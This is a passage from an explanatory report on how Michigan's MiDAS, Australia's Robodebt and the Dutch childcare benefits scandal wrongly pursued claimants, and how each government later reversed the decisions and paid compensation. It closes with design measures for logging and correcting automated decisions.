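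The evidence about individual plaintiffs is more mixed. Patti Jo Cahoo last collected benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case after her former employer said she had quit voluntarily. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her account and emailed her. She later admitted she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. A year later the agency recorded fraud because she had not replied, and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She learned the full amount from her credit report.

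Mendyk had moved, and the agency's letters went to her old address. Between May 2014 and July 2016 the state took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. She accepted that she should have kept her address up to date and that she had reported the wrong wages, but said she had made an honest mistake.

People who have stopped claiming benefits have little reason to read an agency's messages, and the agency treated their silence as proof that they had lied. More careful claimants might have avoided some of this, but the notices were confusing even for people who opened them. Two of them had the same title and form number but different contents. Neither explained why the agency thought the claimant had acted deliberately or mentioned that a person could appeal late for a good reason.

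Some claimants had already sent the agency proof of their innocence. The agency lost or corrupted some records when it moved its data into MiDAS, according to the trade magazine Government Technology. By mid-2014, claimants were showing judges documents that disproved the accusations and that the agency should have had on file. In July 2014, one judge, Nancy Bondar, dismissed a fraud allegation and blamed MiDAS for the notice. The software kept making fraud findings for another 13 months.

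### Reviewing 62,784 cases

So many people appealed that judges could not keep up. The backlog passed 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to a state audit that the television station FOX 17 covered in *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). That summer the agency took back about 8,500 cases to check itself, and in August it stopped the automatic fraud findings. FOX 17 (2015) reported that staff had upheld fraud in only 582 of the first 7,328 cases they checked.

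The next review covered 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone. The agency overturned 93 percent of them and prepared to refund $5.4 million to 2,571 people (FOX 17, *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions*, 2016). Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, responded by demanding a review of every fraud finding (Michigan Public, 2016). The United Auto Workers union, a legal non-profit and several accused claimants had also sued the agency. In early 2017 it settled and halted all collection from people accused under the system (Hector, *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*). The settlement also committed the agency to reviewing the fraud findings.

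The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished its review in August 2017 and reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Opened by the software, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

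Across the two groups, the agency reversed about 44,100 findings, or 70 percent. Some reports give the 85 percent figure as the rate for the whole review, such as the union newspaper article *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). The first batch had a higher reversal rate than the rest. If its 22,427 cases are among the 40,195, the agency reversed about 75 percent of the remaining cases in that group. If it had stopped after the first batch, about 23,000 wrong findings would have stayed in place.

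Investigators seem to have halved the error rate, although the software may have sent them different kinds of cases. Even so, a 44 percent reversal rate is very high for decisions that a person had supposedly checked.

### What a reversal changed

A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. Suppose a claimant misread a form, was overpaid $1,000, and was charged a $4,000 penalty. A reversal cancels the penalty, but the claimant still owes the $1,000. The agency said that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The 93 percent figure is therefore the share of fraud findings that were reversed, and a smaller share of claimants had been paid correctly.

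Some claimants had not been overpaid at all. In May 2017, partway through reviewing the cases that investigators had handled, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published its reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*. In 72 percent of them, it had found fraud by averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15 percent, staff reached the claimant and got new information. In 7.5 percent, information had arrived after the decision and nobody had acted on it.

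The agency reversed the averaged cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers often failed to do. MiDAS had counted silence against the claimant, but the reviewers counted an employer's silence in the claimant's favour. This new default alone was enough to clear many of the files, even though their facts had probably not changed since the original decision.

Only 13 percent of the reversals in that group led to refunds, which averaged about $800. In many of the other cases, the agency had not yet collected any of the penalty. By the end of the whole review, it was refunding $20.8 million.

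The review left out 4,955 cases that appeals had already resolved, about 7 percent of all fraud findings from that period. As a result, someone who appealed in 2014 and lost may have ended up worse off than someone who never appealed.

### Why the date of seizure mattered

The $20.8 million was a refund of money that the agency should not have collected. Grant Bauserman and other claimants had sued the state in 2015 for seizing their property without due process, and they also wanted damages.

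Michigan law gives people six months to bring a claim of this kind against the state. The agency argued that the six months began when it sent the fraud notice. WKAR (2019), a public broadcaster, reported that the Michigan Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument and ruled that the period began when the state took the money. Justice Stephen Markman reasoned that people don't suffer this kind of harm until they lose property.

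The ruling kept the lawsuit alive but excluded everyone from whom the state had first collected before 9 March 2015, six months before the suit. If the agency accused two people on the same day in 2014, then took one person's tax refund in February 2015 and the other's in April, only the second could claim, although the first had been without their money for longer. Karl Williams, one of the original plaintiffs, was excluded because he had filed too late, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. Michigan Public's *“Harsh result” state says, but some in wrongful unemployment fraud claims waited* (2017) reports that he was still losing part of his wages in 2017.

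Short deadlines let a government investigate a complaint while the evidence is fresh. That reason was weak here because the agency had already reviewed the cases by August 2017. The state could still have chosen to compensate the excluded people, but its settlement used the court's cutoff date.

In October 2022 Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement. The agency had first estimated that MiDAS affected more than 40,000 people. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that 8,205 people qualified for the settlement and 3,206 of them (39 percent) made claims. Those claimants were about 8 percent of the agency's first estimate of people affected.

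The number of claims was low even though the state already knew who was eligible. The lawyers and the agency had compiled a list of these people and what each had lost, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023). People on the list still had to submit a registration form by 5 April 2023 and a claim form by 14 April. Because the fund was a fixed amount, the administrators covered the claimants' losses and then divided the rest of the pool for economic losses equally among them, which gave each another $1,139. The judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering 100 percent or more for the people they could represent, but the other 4,999 people on the list got nothing from the fund.

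An old decision could also prevent someone from being paid. Nakeya Brown drove from Florida to the final hearing in January 2024 to contest the administrators' rejection of her claim. She said the state had first taken her tax refund in April 2015, after the cut-off date. But an administrative law judge had ruled that she did not qualify for benefits because she had quit her job, though she denied quitting. Judge Douglas Shapiro sympathised but told her he had no power to change that finding.

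### Robodebt and income averaging

The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, made Michigan's mistake with averages on a much larger scale. Starting in July 2015, the government compared its benefit records with tax office income figures. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach explained that the system spread a person's taxed income evenly over a period, then compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

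Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing. Suppose also, for simplicity, that her benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight.

assumed income = 13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight

supposed overpayment = (500 − 100) × 0.5 = A$200 a fortnight

false debt = 200 × 13 = A$2,600

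She was paid correctly and owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the year, but few people who need benefits for part of the year have such steady earnings. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy said this should have been obvious to the officials in charge, because many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

The system first sent the woman a letter about the discrepancy and asked her to explain it. If she did not give enough information, the government recorded a debt based on the average. The tax office's total did not show in which fortnights she had earned the money, so she had to find payslips or bank statements that did, perhaps from years earlier. Normally whoever claims a debt has to prove it, but the government left her to disprove its estimate. It then took money from her benefits, her tax refund or her bank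 account.

### Tribunals rejected averaging, but the scheme continued

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which requires officials to consider what a person earned in each fortnight. The proposal that ministers took to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would not change. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain documents, later established these facts and found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by early 2017.

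People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won, and its members repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. But winning an appeal cancelled only that person's debt, and the government kept using the method. The chapter *The Automated Welfare State* (2023) reports that tribunal members corrected only 0.05 percent of Robodebts. It argues that this kind of review failed because the government "gamed it", and that court cases stopped the scheme.

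The scheme ended in November 2019, the same month Katherine Prygodicz and others began a class action. The government then conceded that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated only from averaged tax data. In June 2021 the Federal Court of Australia declared such decisions invalid in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*.

### Cancelling A$1.76 billion of debts

Because the whole method was unlawful, Australia could search its own files for debts that relied on averaging and cancel them, without deciding each case again as Michigan did. By the 2021 ruling, it had withdrawn about A$1.763 billion of debts and promised to refund the A$751 million it had collected, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. That money had come from about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The government had never collected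 the other A$1 billion or so, so it only had to change its accounts to cancel those debts.

A drawback of cancelling all the debts was that some of the people charged had probably been overpaid. The government could no longer show who had been overpaid or by how much, and checking hundreds of thousands of old files would have kept everyone else waiting. Among the people whose debts it had properly recalculated before the scheme ended, about 13,000 had paid more than they owed.

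The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, mostly as interest on the money the government had wrongly held. The roughly 394,000 people who had paid received a share without having to register, averaging less than A$300 each. The lawsuit covered 648,000 people, and the other 254,000 or so received nothing. Some of them had never paid anything but may have spent months worrying about a false debt.

### Registering for A$475 million

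The Royal Commission published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. The documents suggested that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had not cared whether it was. In 2024, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, two of the people bound by the first settlement, used this evidence to try to reopen that settlement. The government agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation, and Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026.

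This time people had to register. The government wrote to them in November 2025 by post, email, text message or online inbox. The deadline was 6 March 2026, though the court also accepted registrations made by 15 May. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, anyone who did nothing would get no money and would still lose the right to sue.

Beach put registrations at about 116,000 and the registration rate at around 34.4 percent, which implies a total of roughly 340,000 people. In *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, Garbutt-Young reported about 125,000 registrations and an estimated 450,000 people affected, a registration rate of about 28 percent.

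| Remedy | What the person had to do | People reached |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of debts (A$1.763 billion) | Nothing | About 433,000 |
| 2021 settlement (A$112 million) | Nothing | About 394,000 |
| 2026 settlement (A$475 million) | Register, then choose a type of payment | About 125,000 registered |

The comparison is not entirely fair to the 2026 settlement, because the government's files show how much each person paid but not who became ill or lost a home because of the debt. People who want compensation for such harm have to describe it, and they can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$20,000 for distress and similar losses and up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness.

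But most people who registered seem likely to choose a fixed payment. Those who had repaid a wrong debt get A$1,750 without proving any harm, and the government already knew who they were because it had paid them a share of the first settlement in 2022. One objector argued that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they needed to register, since they had not had to before. Beach accepted that some people in the group struggle with any bureaucracy, but he approved the requirement because the new settlement was more complex.

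Registration may also have been required because the fund could not afford to pay everyone A$1,750. After paying the company that funded the lawsuit and a few smaller costs, the fund holds about A$440 million. Paying that amount to all 394,000 people who had repaid money would have taken about A$690 million, so the fund can afford it only because most people did not register. Dividing the fund equally among them would have given each about A$1,100 and left nothing for those with the most serious injuries.

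The two approaches could have been combined. An automatic payment of A$500 to each of the 394,000 people would have cost A$197 million and left more than half of the fund for individual claims. Instead, any money left over returns to the government, which therefore gains if people do not claim. Michigan at least divided its remaining money among people who had claimed. After its childcare benefits scandal, the Netherlands also had to choose between quick standard payments and individual assessment.

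Registration is also expensive to administer. The government is paying up to A$60 million, and the current estimate of A$56.9 million is about A$455 for each person registered, more than the average payment in the first settlement.

### What set off each reversal

| | Michigan | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions began | October 2013 | July 2015 |
| They stopped | August 2015 | November 2019 |
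| Government reversed them in bulk | 2015 to August 2017 | Before June 2021 |
| Court approved compensation | January 2024 | June 2021 and June 2026 |
| Final payments expected | 2024 | 2028 |

In Michigan, appeals helped to set off the reversal because there were too many for the judges to hear. The backlog led staff to check a few thousand cases, and the results were so bad that the rest became hard to defend. Pressure from journalists, Levin, the federal labour department and the lawsuit then extended the review to everyone who had not appealed. In Australia, the tribunals dealt with far too few cases to cause a similar crisis, so the government could treat each loss as isolated until people sued over the method itself.

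Both agencies could have discovered the problem much earlier and at little cost. By reviewing a random sample of 400 automatic fraud findings in early 2014, Michigan could have learned the error rate to within about four percentage points. The state has since banned fraud findings that rest only on a mismatch found by a computer. That law would stop MiDAS's automatic decisions but not an examiner who follows the same faulty rules. An agency that used the old findings to train a model would also have to correct the labels, as described earlier.

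### What the money did not repair

Some people died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices, and two mothers who had lost their sons spoke at the settlement hearing. Beach wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering the scheme had caused. The 2026 settlement lets people claim if a false debt contributed to the death of someone close to them and they became mentally ill as a result. They have to prove both, and they cannot take a fixed payment.

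People who asked for an individual assessment will wait longest for compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, gives mid-2028 as the likely start of those payments, so a person who received a false debt in 2016 may wait 12 years.

The payments could also have reduced claimants' benefits, because compensation can normally count as income. The government is changing the law to prevent this, according to the Australian Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. Claimants still have to tell the benefits agency if their bank balance changes, so someone who saves the compensation could have to report it to the agency that wrongly took their money.

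In Michigan, Democratic lawmakers complained that the 2017 refunds did not cover late fees and court charges, and that some families had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. The later settlement set aside $4.4 million for hardships such as eviction and bankruptcy, and 969 people were due to receive an average of $4,131. Some people accused through MiDAS were still failing credit checks years later, according to Carr. The refunds corrected the agency's account but did not remove any missed mortgage payments from lenders' files.

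A correction can also fail to reach the person it concerns, as happened in Mendyk's case. In October 2016 the agency reconsidered her case and mailed the new decision, but the letter came back as undeliverable. She filed for bankruptcy two months later, and the agency opposed cancelling her debt. In April 2017 she agreed to a court judgment in which she admitted fraud and promised to pay $6,793.70.

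## The Netherlands: blacklists and the childcare benefits recovery

Michigan and Australia mostly refunded money the state should not have taken. The Dutch government promised more to parents whom its tax administration had wrongly pursued over childcare benefits. It paid them compensation, cleared many of their debts to other creditors and tried to explain to each parent what had happened, year by year. The effort had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025 and was still unfinished a year later. It also depended on old files, some of which the tax administration should have deleted long before.

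### How a small fault became a large debt

The Dutch childcare allowance covers a percentage of what parents pay a nursery or childminder. Suppose a mother has nursery costs of €10,000 a year and receives 90 percent of them, or €9,000, but can prove only €9,900 of her payments when the tax administration checks. A proportionate correction would reclaim 90 percent of the unproven €100, which is €90. For years the tax administration would instead have reclaimed the whole €9,000. Until 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted that the law required this.

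Unlike the Michigan and Australian systems, the Dutch one included machine learning. From 2013 a risk model scored applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The model learned from past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

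The model affected which parents were checked, and the repayment rule set how much they owed if staff found a gap in their paperwork. Suppose one parent in ten has a small gap, whatever her score. If staff check half of the 1,000 parents with high scores and 5 percent of the 1,000 with low scores, they will find 50 gaps in the first group and five in the second. Under a proportionate rule, the 50 parents in the first group would owe perhaps €90 each. Under the Dutch rule they could owe €9,000 each, although parents with low scores were just as likely to have gaps.

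The scandal came to light in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

### The fraud list

The tax administration, which also ran benefits at the time, kept a list called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or fraud identification facility. Between 2013 and 2020, staff used it to record signs of possible fraud by about 250,000 people or more. An entry could start with a tip or an enquiry from another agency, and staff could add a name without establishing fraud.

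In April 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the minister of finance €3.7 million for the list. The breakdown is in the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022):

| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| No legal basis for the list | €1,000,000 |
| No specific purpose described in advance | €750,000 |
| Incorrect and obsolete information | €750,000 |
| Poor security | €500,000 |
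| Waiting over a year to consult the internal privacy supervisor | €450,000 |
| Storing the data for far too long | €250,000 |

The lack of a defined purpose helps explain why entries stayed, since an organisation that has never decided what a list is for can't tell when it no longer needs an entry.

Obsolete data and over-long storage are different faults. Suppose an official records in 2014 that the office is investigating a florist, and the investigation clears him in 2015. The entry is then obsolete, and somebody has to update it. If the retention period is three years, keeping the entry past 2017 is also over-long storage. Scheduled deletion would remove it in 2017, but until then only adding the investigation's result could correct it.

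The fine came to about €15 for each person listed, and none of it went to them. A ministry paid it into the state treasury, so it cost the government nothing overall. Any pressure on the tax administration had to come from the published findings.

### Seventy thousand applications

The cabinet expected several thousand victims when it decided in 2020 to compensate parents, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Parents had to apply, normally by the end of 2023. The counts below come from the Dutch finance ministry's progress report (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen*, 2026).

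| Date | Parents who had applied | Full assessments finished | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 31,325 | 1,607 | 29,718 |
| December 2021 | 49,491 | 5,333 | 44,158 |
| December 2022 | 59,417 | 20,435 | 38,982 |
| December 2023 | 68,376 | 34,911 | 33,465 |
| December 2025 | 69,577 | 69,218 | 359 |

Between April and December 2021, the recovery office, known as UHT, finished about 3,700 assessments. At that pace, it would have needed nearly eight more years to assess the parents then waiting.

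The government reduced the harm of this delay by paying early. UHT first made a quick check of each application and paid €30,000 to parents who passed. In the full assessment that followed, a caseworker searched the systems for each benefit year, listened to the parent's account, explained the findings and apologised on the government's behalf if the parent had been right.

The quick check turned away many people who later qualified. By the end of 2025 UHT had recognised 43,753 parents as wronged. About a third of them, 14,805, had failed the quick check, according to the government's answers to the lower house of parliament in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Another 5,286 parents failed the quick check and gave up their full assessment. The published totals imply that about 34,500 parents who failed continued with the full assessment, and that roughly 43 percent of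 them qualified. If the same share held among those who gave up, about 2,300 wronged parents left with nothing. The real number is probably lower, since people with weak cases had more reason to stop.

Whenever UHT planned to refuse compensation for a given year, it had to send the case to an independent committee, even if the parent had not asked for a review. The committee handled about 34,500 cases. In 2025 it disagreed with UHT in just over 3 percent of cases, and UHT followed its advice every time. The committee reviewed only planned refusals, so it could not catch mistaken approvals.

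### Objections, files and missed deadlines

Many cases stayed open after the assessments were finished. By the end of 2025, parents and others had filed 19,903 objections, of which 8,703 were still open. In the last four months of that year, UHT closed about 460 objections each month while about 450 new ones arrived, so the backlog shrank by only 51 over the four months. New objections should become rarer now that the assessments are done, but even if none had arrived after December, clearing the backlog at that rate would have taken until the summer of 2027.

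UHT fully upheld 21 percent of the objections that ended in a formal decision and partly upheld 16 percent. Most successful objections changed the calculation or added a year that nobody had assessed. Only 92 parents moved from "not wronged" to "wronged" through an objection, so the objections were mainly about how much UHT paid.

Dutch law allows 12 weeks to decide an objection when a committee advises on it, plus one six-week extension. In late 2025 the committee's advice alone took 21 weeks on average, counted from the day the committee had a complete file. Before that, staff had to assemble the file by gathering documents from several systems and blacking out personal details, which took 91 days on average in 2025 and 45 days in early 2026. A file could run from a few dozen pages to more than a thousand.

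A parent whose decision is overdue can ask a court to set a deadline. Courts had done so 17,937 times by the end of 2025, and UHT missed the deadline in 14,083 cases, or almost four out of five. Court orders don't add caseworkers. If 1,000 parents obtain orders for the same three months and the office can finish 400 cases in that time, it will miss 600 deadlines whatever the penalty. Orders may also delay decisions for parents who never went to court.

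Courts also disagree about penalty payments. Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation that helps settle parents' claims, drew attention to a July 2026 ruling in which a court imposed them and declined to follow the Council of State.

The recovery went better with debts. By March 2026 the government had helped 99 percent of the recognised parents who owed money to public bodies. Of the parents who reported private debts, 99 percent had a decision, but this figure leaves out anyone who never reported one.

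### The €30,000 minimum

UHT calculates the main payment with a formula. Let *L* be the allowance that a parent wrongly lost, and *h* the number of half-years between the first bad news and the decision. Leaving aside interest and legal costs,

payment = *L* + 0.25*L* + 500*h*, with a minimum of €30,000

Suppose the trouble began in early 2014 and UHT decided in early 2024, so that *h* is 20.

| Allowance wrongly lost | Result of the formula | Amount paid |
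|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | €11,250 | €30,000 |
| €9,000 | €21,250 | €30,000 |
| €40,000 | €60,000 | €60,000 |

After ten years, every parent who lost up to €16,000 receives the same minimum payment. The €500 for each half-year compensates for distress while a case continues, but it doesn't increase the payment to a parent whose total stays below that minimum.

About 61 percent of recognised parents ended up with €30,000, and the average was about €40,400. UHT had paid a little over €1.7 billion in total, a quarter of the operation's cost. The rest includes debt relief, help from local councils and payments to children and former partners, as well as overhead.

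The minimum payment is generous to parents with small losses, and members of parliament asked how often it exceeded the actual damage. The government replied with the distribution of payments but did not give a number, which would have been hard to produce because the minimum existed so that nobody had to measure the damage first.

The flat payment also failed to replace many individual assessments. Only 3,337 parents took the €30,000 and declined the full assessment. At least 8,000 others who had passed the quick check went through the full assessment and ended with the same €30,000. They did receive an explanation and an apology, which may have mattered to them, but caseworkers spent time on these assessments while tens of thousands of parents were still waiting.

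### Two flat-rate routes for further damage

Some parents lost far more than the formula covers, such as a house or a business. Until recently they had to prove this to a committee that assessed actual damage case by case. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), about 9,000 parents were waiting and the committee could help about 900 a year, so the last of them would wait about ten years.

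On the advice of a commission led by Van Dam, the government moved to two simpler routes. A parent can tell their story to SGH, which works out an amount from it, or list the damage on MijnHerstel, the ministry's online service. Both routes use the same standard amounts and aim for a settlement. They also presume that the wrongful reclaim caused the misfortunes that happened around the same time, so a parent who was evicted during those years does not have to show that the debt led to the eviction.

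Parents who reject the standard offer can ask for an individual calculation, where they have to make the causal link to their losses plausible. The ministry expects many of them to get less this way, and they can't go back to the standard offer. The ban on going back may keep the queue for individual calculations short, but it also puts pressure on people with unusual losses, who have to give up a guaranteed sum for an unknown one.

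The presumption doesn't fit everyone. A small repayment is unlikely to have cost a parent their home, so the ministry has not simply opened the flat-rate routes to parents with small reclaims. It has also kept out parents who rightly had to repay but whom staff wrongly labelled as acting with "intent or gross negligence", a label that barred them from paying in instalments. Their harm came from having to pay at once, which a standard table built around wrongful reclaims would not measure.

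By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had applied for compensation for further damage, and about 3,300 had a settlement or decision. The cabinet wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH was closing about 300 cases a month in September 2026 but needed to close at least 675. In the 15 months left before the deadline, SGH would close about 4,500 cases at the September rate and about 10,100 at the minimum required rate.

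The ministry's online service can make an offer in about a month, a third of the time SGH takes, yet four out of five parents choose SGH. People whom the tax administration disbelieved may well prefer to talk to someone outside the ministry, even if it takes longer. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a newspaper report that parents wait 180 days before SGH starts on their claim. In October the state secretary responsible repeated in *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026) that the 2027 target was under pressure, and blamed the pace of both objections and damage claims.

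### Compensation for people who may not have been wronged

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents recognised as victims had not been victims. According to NL Times, NRC's evidence came from seven people close to the operation and from internal emails and memos. The tax administration had stopped these parents' allowances, apparently without first sending a "stop letter" that gave them a chance to respond. The government treated a missing letter as proof of bias and paid them €30,000 or more. But many of the letters existed, and officials had pointed to the records from the start. Successive state secretaries knew of the records but blocked their use. In early 2026 government auditors confirmed that the records were accurate.

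If the figure is right, nearly half of the recognised parents should not have qualified, and the minimum payments to them alone cost at least €600 million. The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure, but replied that nobody could reach a sound conclusion without reassessing every file, and that at the start people widely assumed the letter records were incomplete. A record of a sent letter also doesn't prove that the recipient read it, as Michigan's notices showed.

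Believing parents when the files lacked information was a reasonable reaction to a system that had presumed them guilty. Leaving the letter records unexamined for years is harder to defend. As in Michigan, checking a small sample early could have settled the matter, and UHT could still have given parents the benefit of the doubt wherever a letter was missing.

Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the mistake also slowed down help for other victims. The government does not plan to reclaim the money or to find out how much it paid wrongly, and the parents it paid by mistake can still apply for further damages. Leaving the payments alone seems right, because demanding €30,000 back from families years later would repeat much of the original harm. But the government could count the wrong payments without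 reclaiming them.

### The data vault

Recovery staff needed records of what the tax administration had done, but data protection law required the administration to delete old personal data. In 2019, when it was late in complying with the GDPR, it had responded to this requirement by moving old files into a closed digital store called the data vault. It told parliament it would review them afterwards.

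It moved the files in bulk, mixing unique documents with copies and work papers with private ones, and replaced each file with a small HTML file pointing to the vault. According to an April 2026 letter to the Tweede Kamer, when a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy demanded documents, the tax administration's search left out HTML files, so it missed the pointers and the files they pointed to.

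A plan to delete the files led to their rediscovery. Staff working on better record-keeping asked the benefits office to help clean up the vault. In July 2025 the office warned that the vault might contain papers about the childcare scandal that the inquiry had never received, according to the Ministerie van Financiën memo *Afronding inventarisatie/quickscan Datakluis Dienst Toeslagen* (2026). If a program had emptied the vault on schedule, as storage rules would normally require, nobody would have known what was in it.

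The vault therefore left the tax administration holding personal data that it might have had no right to keep, and parents could not use those data as proof. The GDPR's exception for legal claims might have justified keeping some of the files, but nobody had sorted the tens of millions of documents to find out which.

The FSV list raises the same conflict. The tax administration switched it off in 2020, but the people on it need to see their entries to find out why officials refused them a payment plan or examined their tax returns. Members of parliament say the ministry claimed for six years that the original fraud lists no longer existed, and that raw data from such lists have now turned up in the vault. The government says it wants to give people access to the data about them in FSV and the vault. Deleting the list in 2020 would have ended the unlawful storage but also destroyed the evidence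 of it. Blocking all ordinary use of the list while keeping it searchable for the people on it would have served them better.

The ministry hired BDO (2026), an accounting firm, to investigate the vault, including compliance with the GDPR and the law on public archives. Dagblad010's *Gedupeerde ouders en ondernemers doen aangifte vanwege datakluis* (2026) reports that hundreds of parents and business owners filed a criminal complaint through two organisations in August 2026, accusing officials of withholding evidence. The state secretaries regretted not telling parliament about the vault sooner. One of them, Eelco Eerenberg, declined to file a complaint against his own officials while it was unclear whether anyone had deliberately withheld documents, according to Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026).

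Missing proof can still affect parents' claims. UHT tells a parent whether it has found an "intent or gross negligence" label in the files. If it has found none, the parent can ask for another search, but must suggest which year and allowance to check and why a label might exist.

### The children

The main compensation went to the parent who had applied for the allowance, and children received separate standard payments. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for damage suffered by the children of a wronged parent. A week later, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the state secretary about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026). If the ruling stands, other children may also bring claims, just as the government hopes to finish the recovery.

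Authorities removed thousands of children from affected families, and the children still do not know exactly why, according to EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026). In autumn 2026, about 300 of them asked parliament in a letter for a new review of their files. Elianne Zijlstra, a professor at the University of Groningen, said researchers there had been ready for years to carry out the review.

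## How to build correction and expiry into a decision pipeline

Dutch caseworkers had to piece old decisions together from scattered files, partly because nobody had designed the original system with reversal in mind. An agency that builds or buys a new system can plan for it. In Pettifer's case, if an official now makes the final decision, the pipeline has five stages:

1. The benefits agency imports a travel entry from the border agency.
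2. A matching program sets a fraud flag, and a model combines the flag with other facts to give a risk score.
3. An official looks at the score, stops her allowance and bills her for past payments.
4. The agency sends her a letter, collects the debt and passes the flag to the housing agency.
5. Engineers use her case to train the next version of the model.

Eight measures would make these stages easier to reverse. The evidence for them is mostly indirect, because it comes from programmes that lacked them.

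### Logging how each decision was made

For every decision, the agency stores the facts as they stood that day, the version of the rule or model, the score and what the official did with it. If Pettifer complains, a reviewer can run the same model on the same facts and should get the same score. The reviewer can then remove the false travel entry and run the model again. If her score falls from 91 to 12, the false entry caused the high score.

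Landau and colleagues also recommend keeping the model's parameters and full documentation of its training data. Some AI systems give different answers to the same question, so the agency also has to store their answers. The log for a scoring model takes little storage, since a million decisions with 50 facts each come to 50 million values, which fit on an ordinary laptop.

Italy's 2025 law requires public bodies to make their use of AI traceable, whereas Britain has no law requiring logs of automated decisions, according to Ferrari Zumbini. US agencies can leave some AI use unrecorded. Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a summary or draft counts as one depends partly on whether the agency relied on it in a decision. Using AI for "personal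 convenience" falls outside the retention rules, according to Will's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (2026).

A caseworker might stop Pettifer's allowance after reading a chatbot's summary of her file. If the summary left out her payslips and nobody kept a copy of it, a reviewer would find a complete file and no explanation for the mistake. The agency probably should have kept the summary because the caseworker relied on it, but the caseworker may have seen it as a convenience.

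A log is also useless if only the supplier can read it. Landau and colleagues want contracts to require systems that people can challenge, and want to stop suppliers from blocking a challenge by claiming trade secrecy.

### Linking decisions to the data behind them

If each log entry names the records behind a decision, a program can also start from a record and find the decisions that used it. When the border agency corrects Pettifer's travel entry, the program finds the stopped allowance, the debt and the row in the training data, and lists them for a new decision. This addresses the most common propagation failure, in which an agency corrects the record but leaves the decision unchanged.

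The workload is manageable if software reruns the affected decisions and staff review only those whose outcome changes. Suppose the border agency corrects 2,000 entries a month and each one was used in three decisions. The software reruns 6,000 decisions. If the outcome stays the same in 90 percent of them, staff have to review 600.

Links fail when two agencies number their cases differently, as Utah's courts and police did. They also don't record informal influence, such as an official remembering the flag when deciding something else. Correcting an entry can reduce a person's benefit as well as restore it, so an agency has to decide in advance what the program may do by itself.

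Estonia avoids some of this by limiting copies. Ferrari Zumbini describes X-Road, a system that connects the country's public databases and logs each access with its purpose. The law forbids agencies to store the same information in more than one database, so a correction or a mistake reaches every later user at once. Past decisions still need links to the entries they used, because changing an entry does not change what officials have already done with it.

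### Checking the expiry date each time someone reads a record

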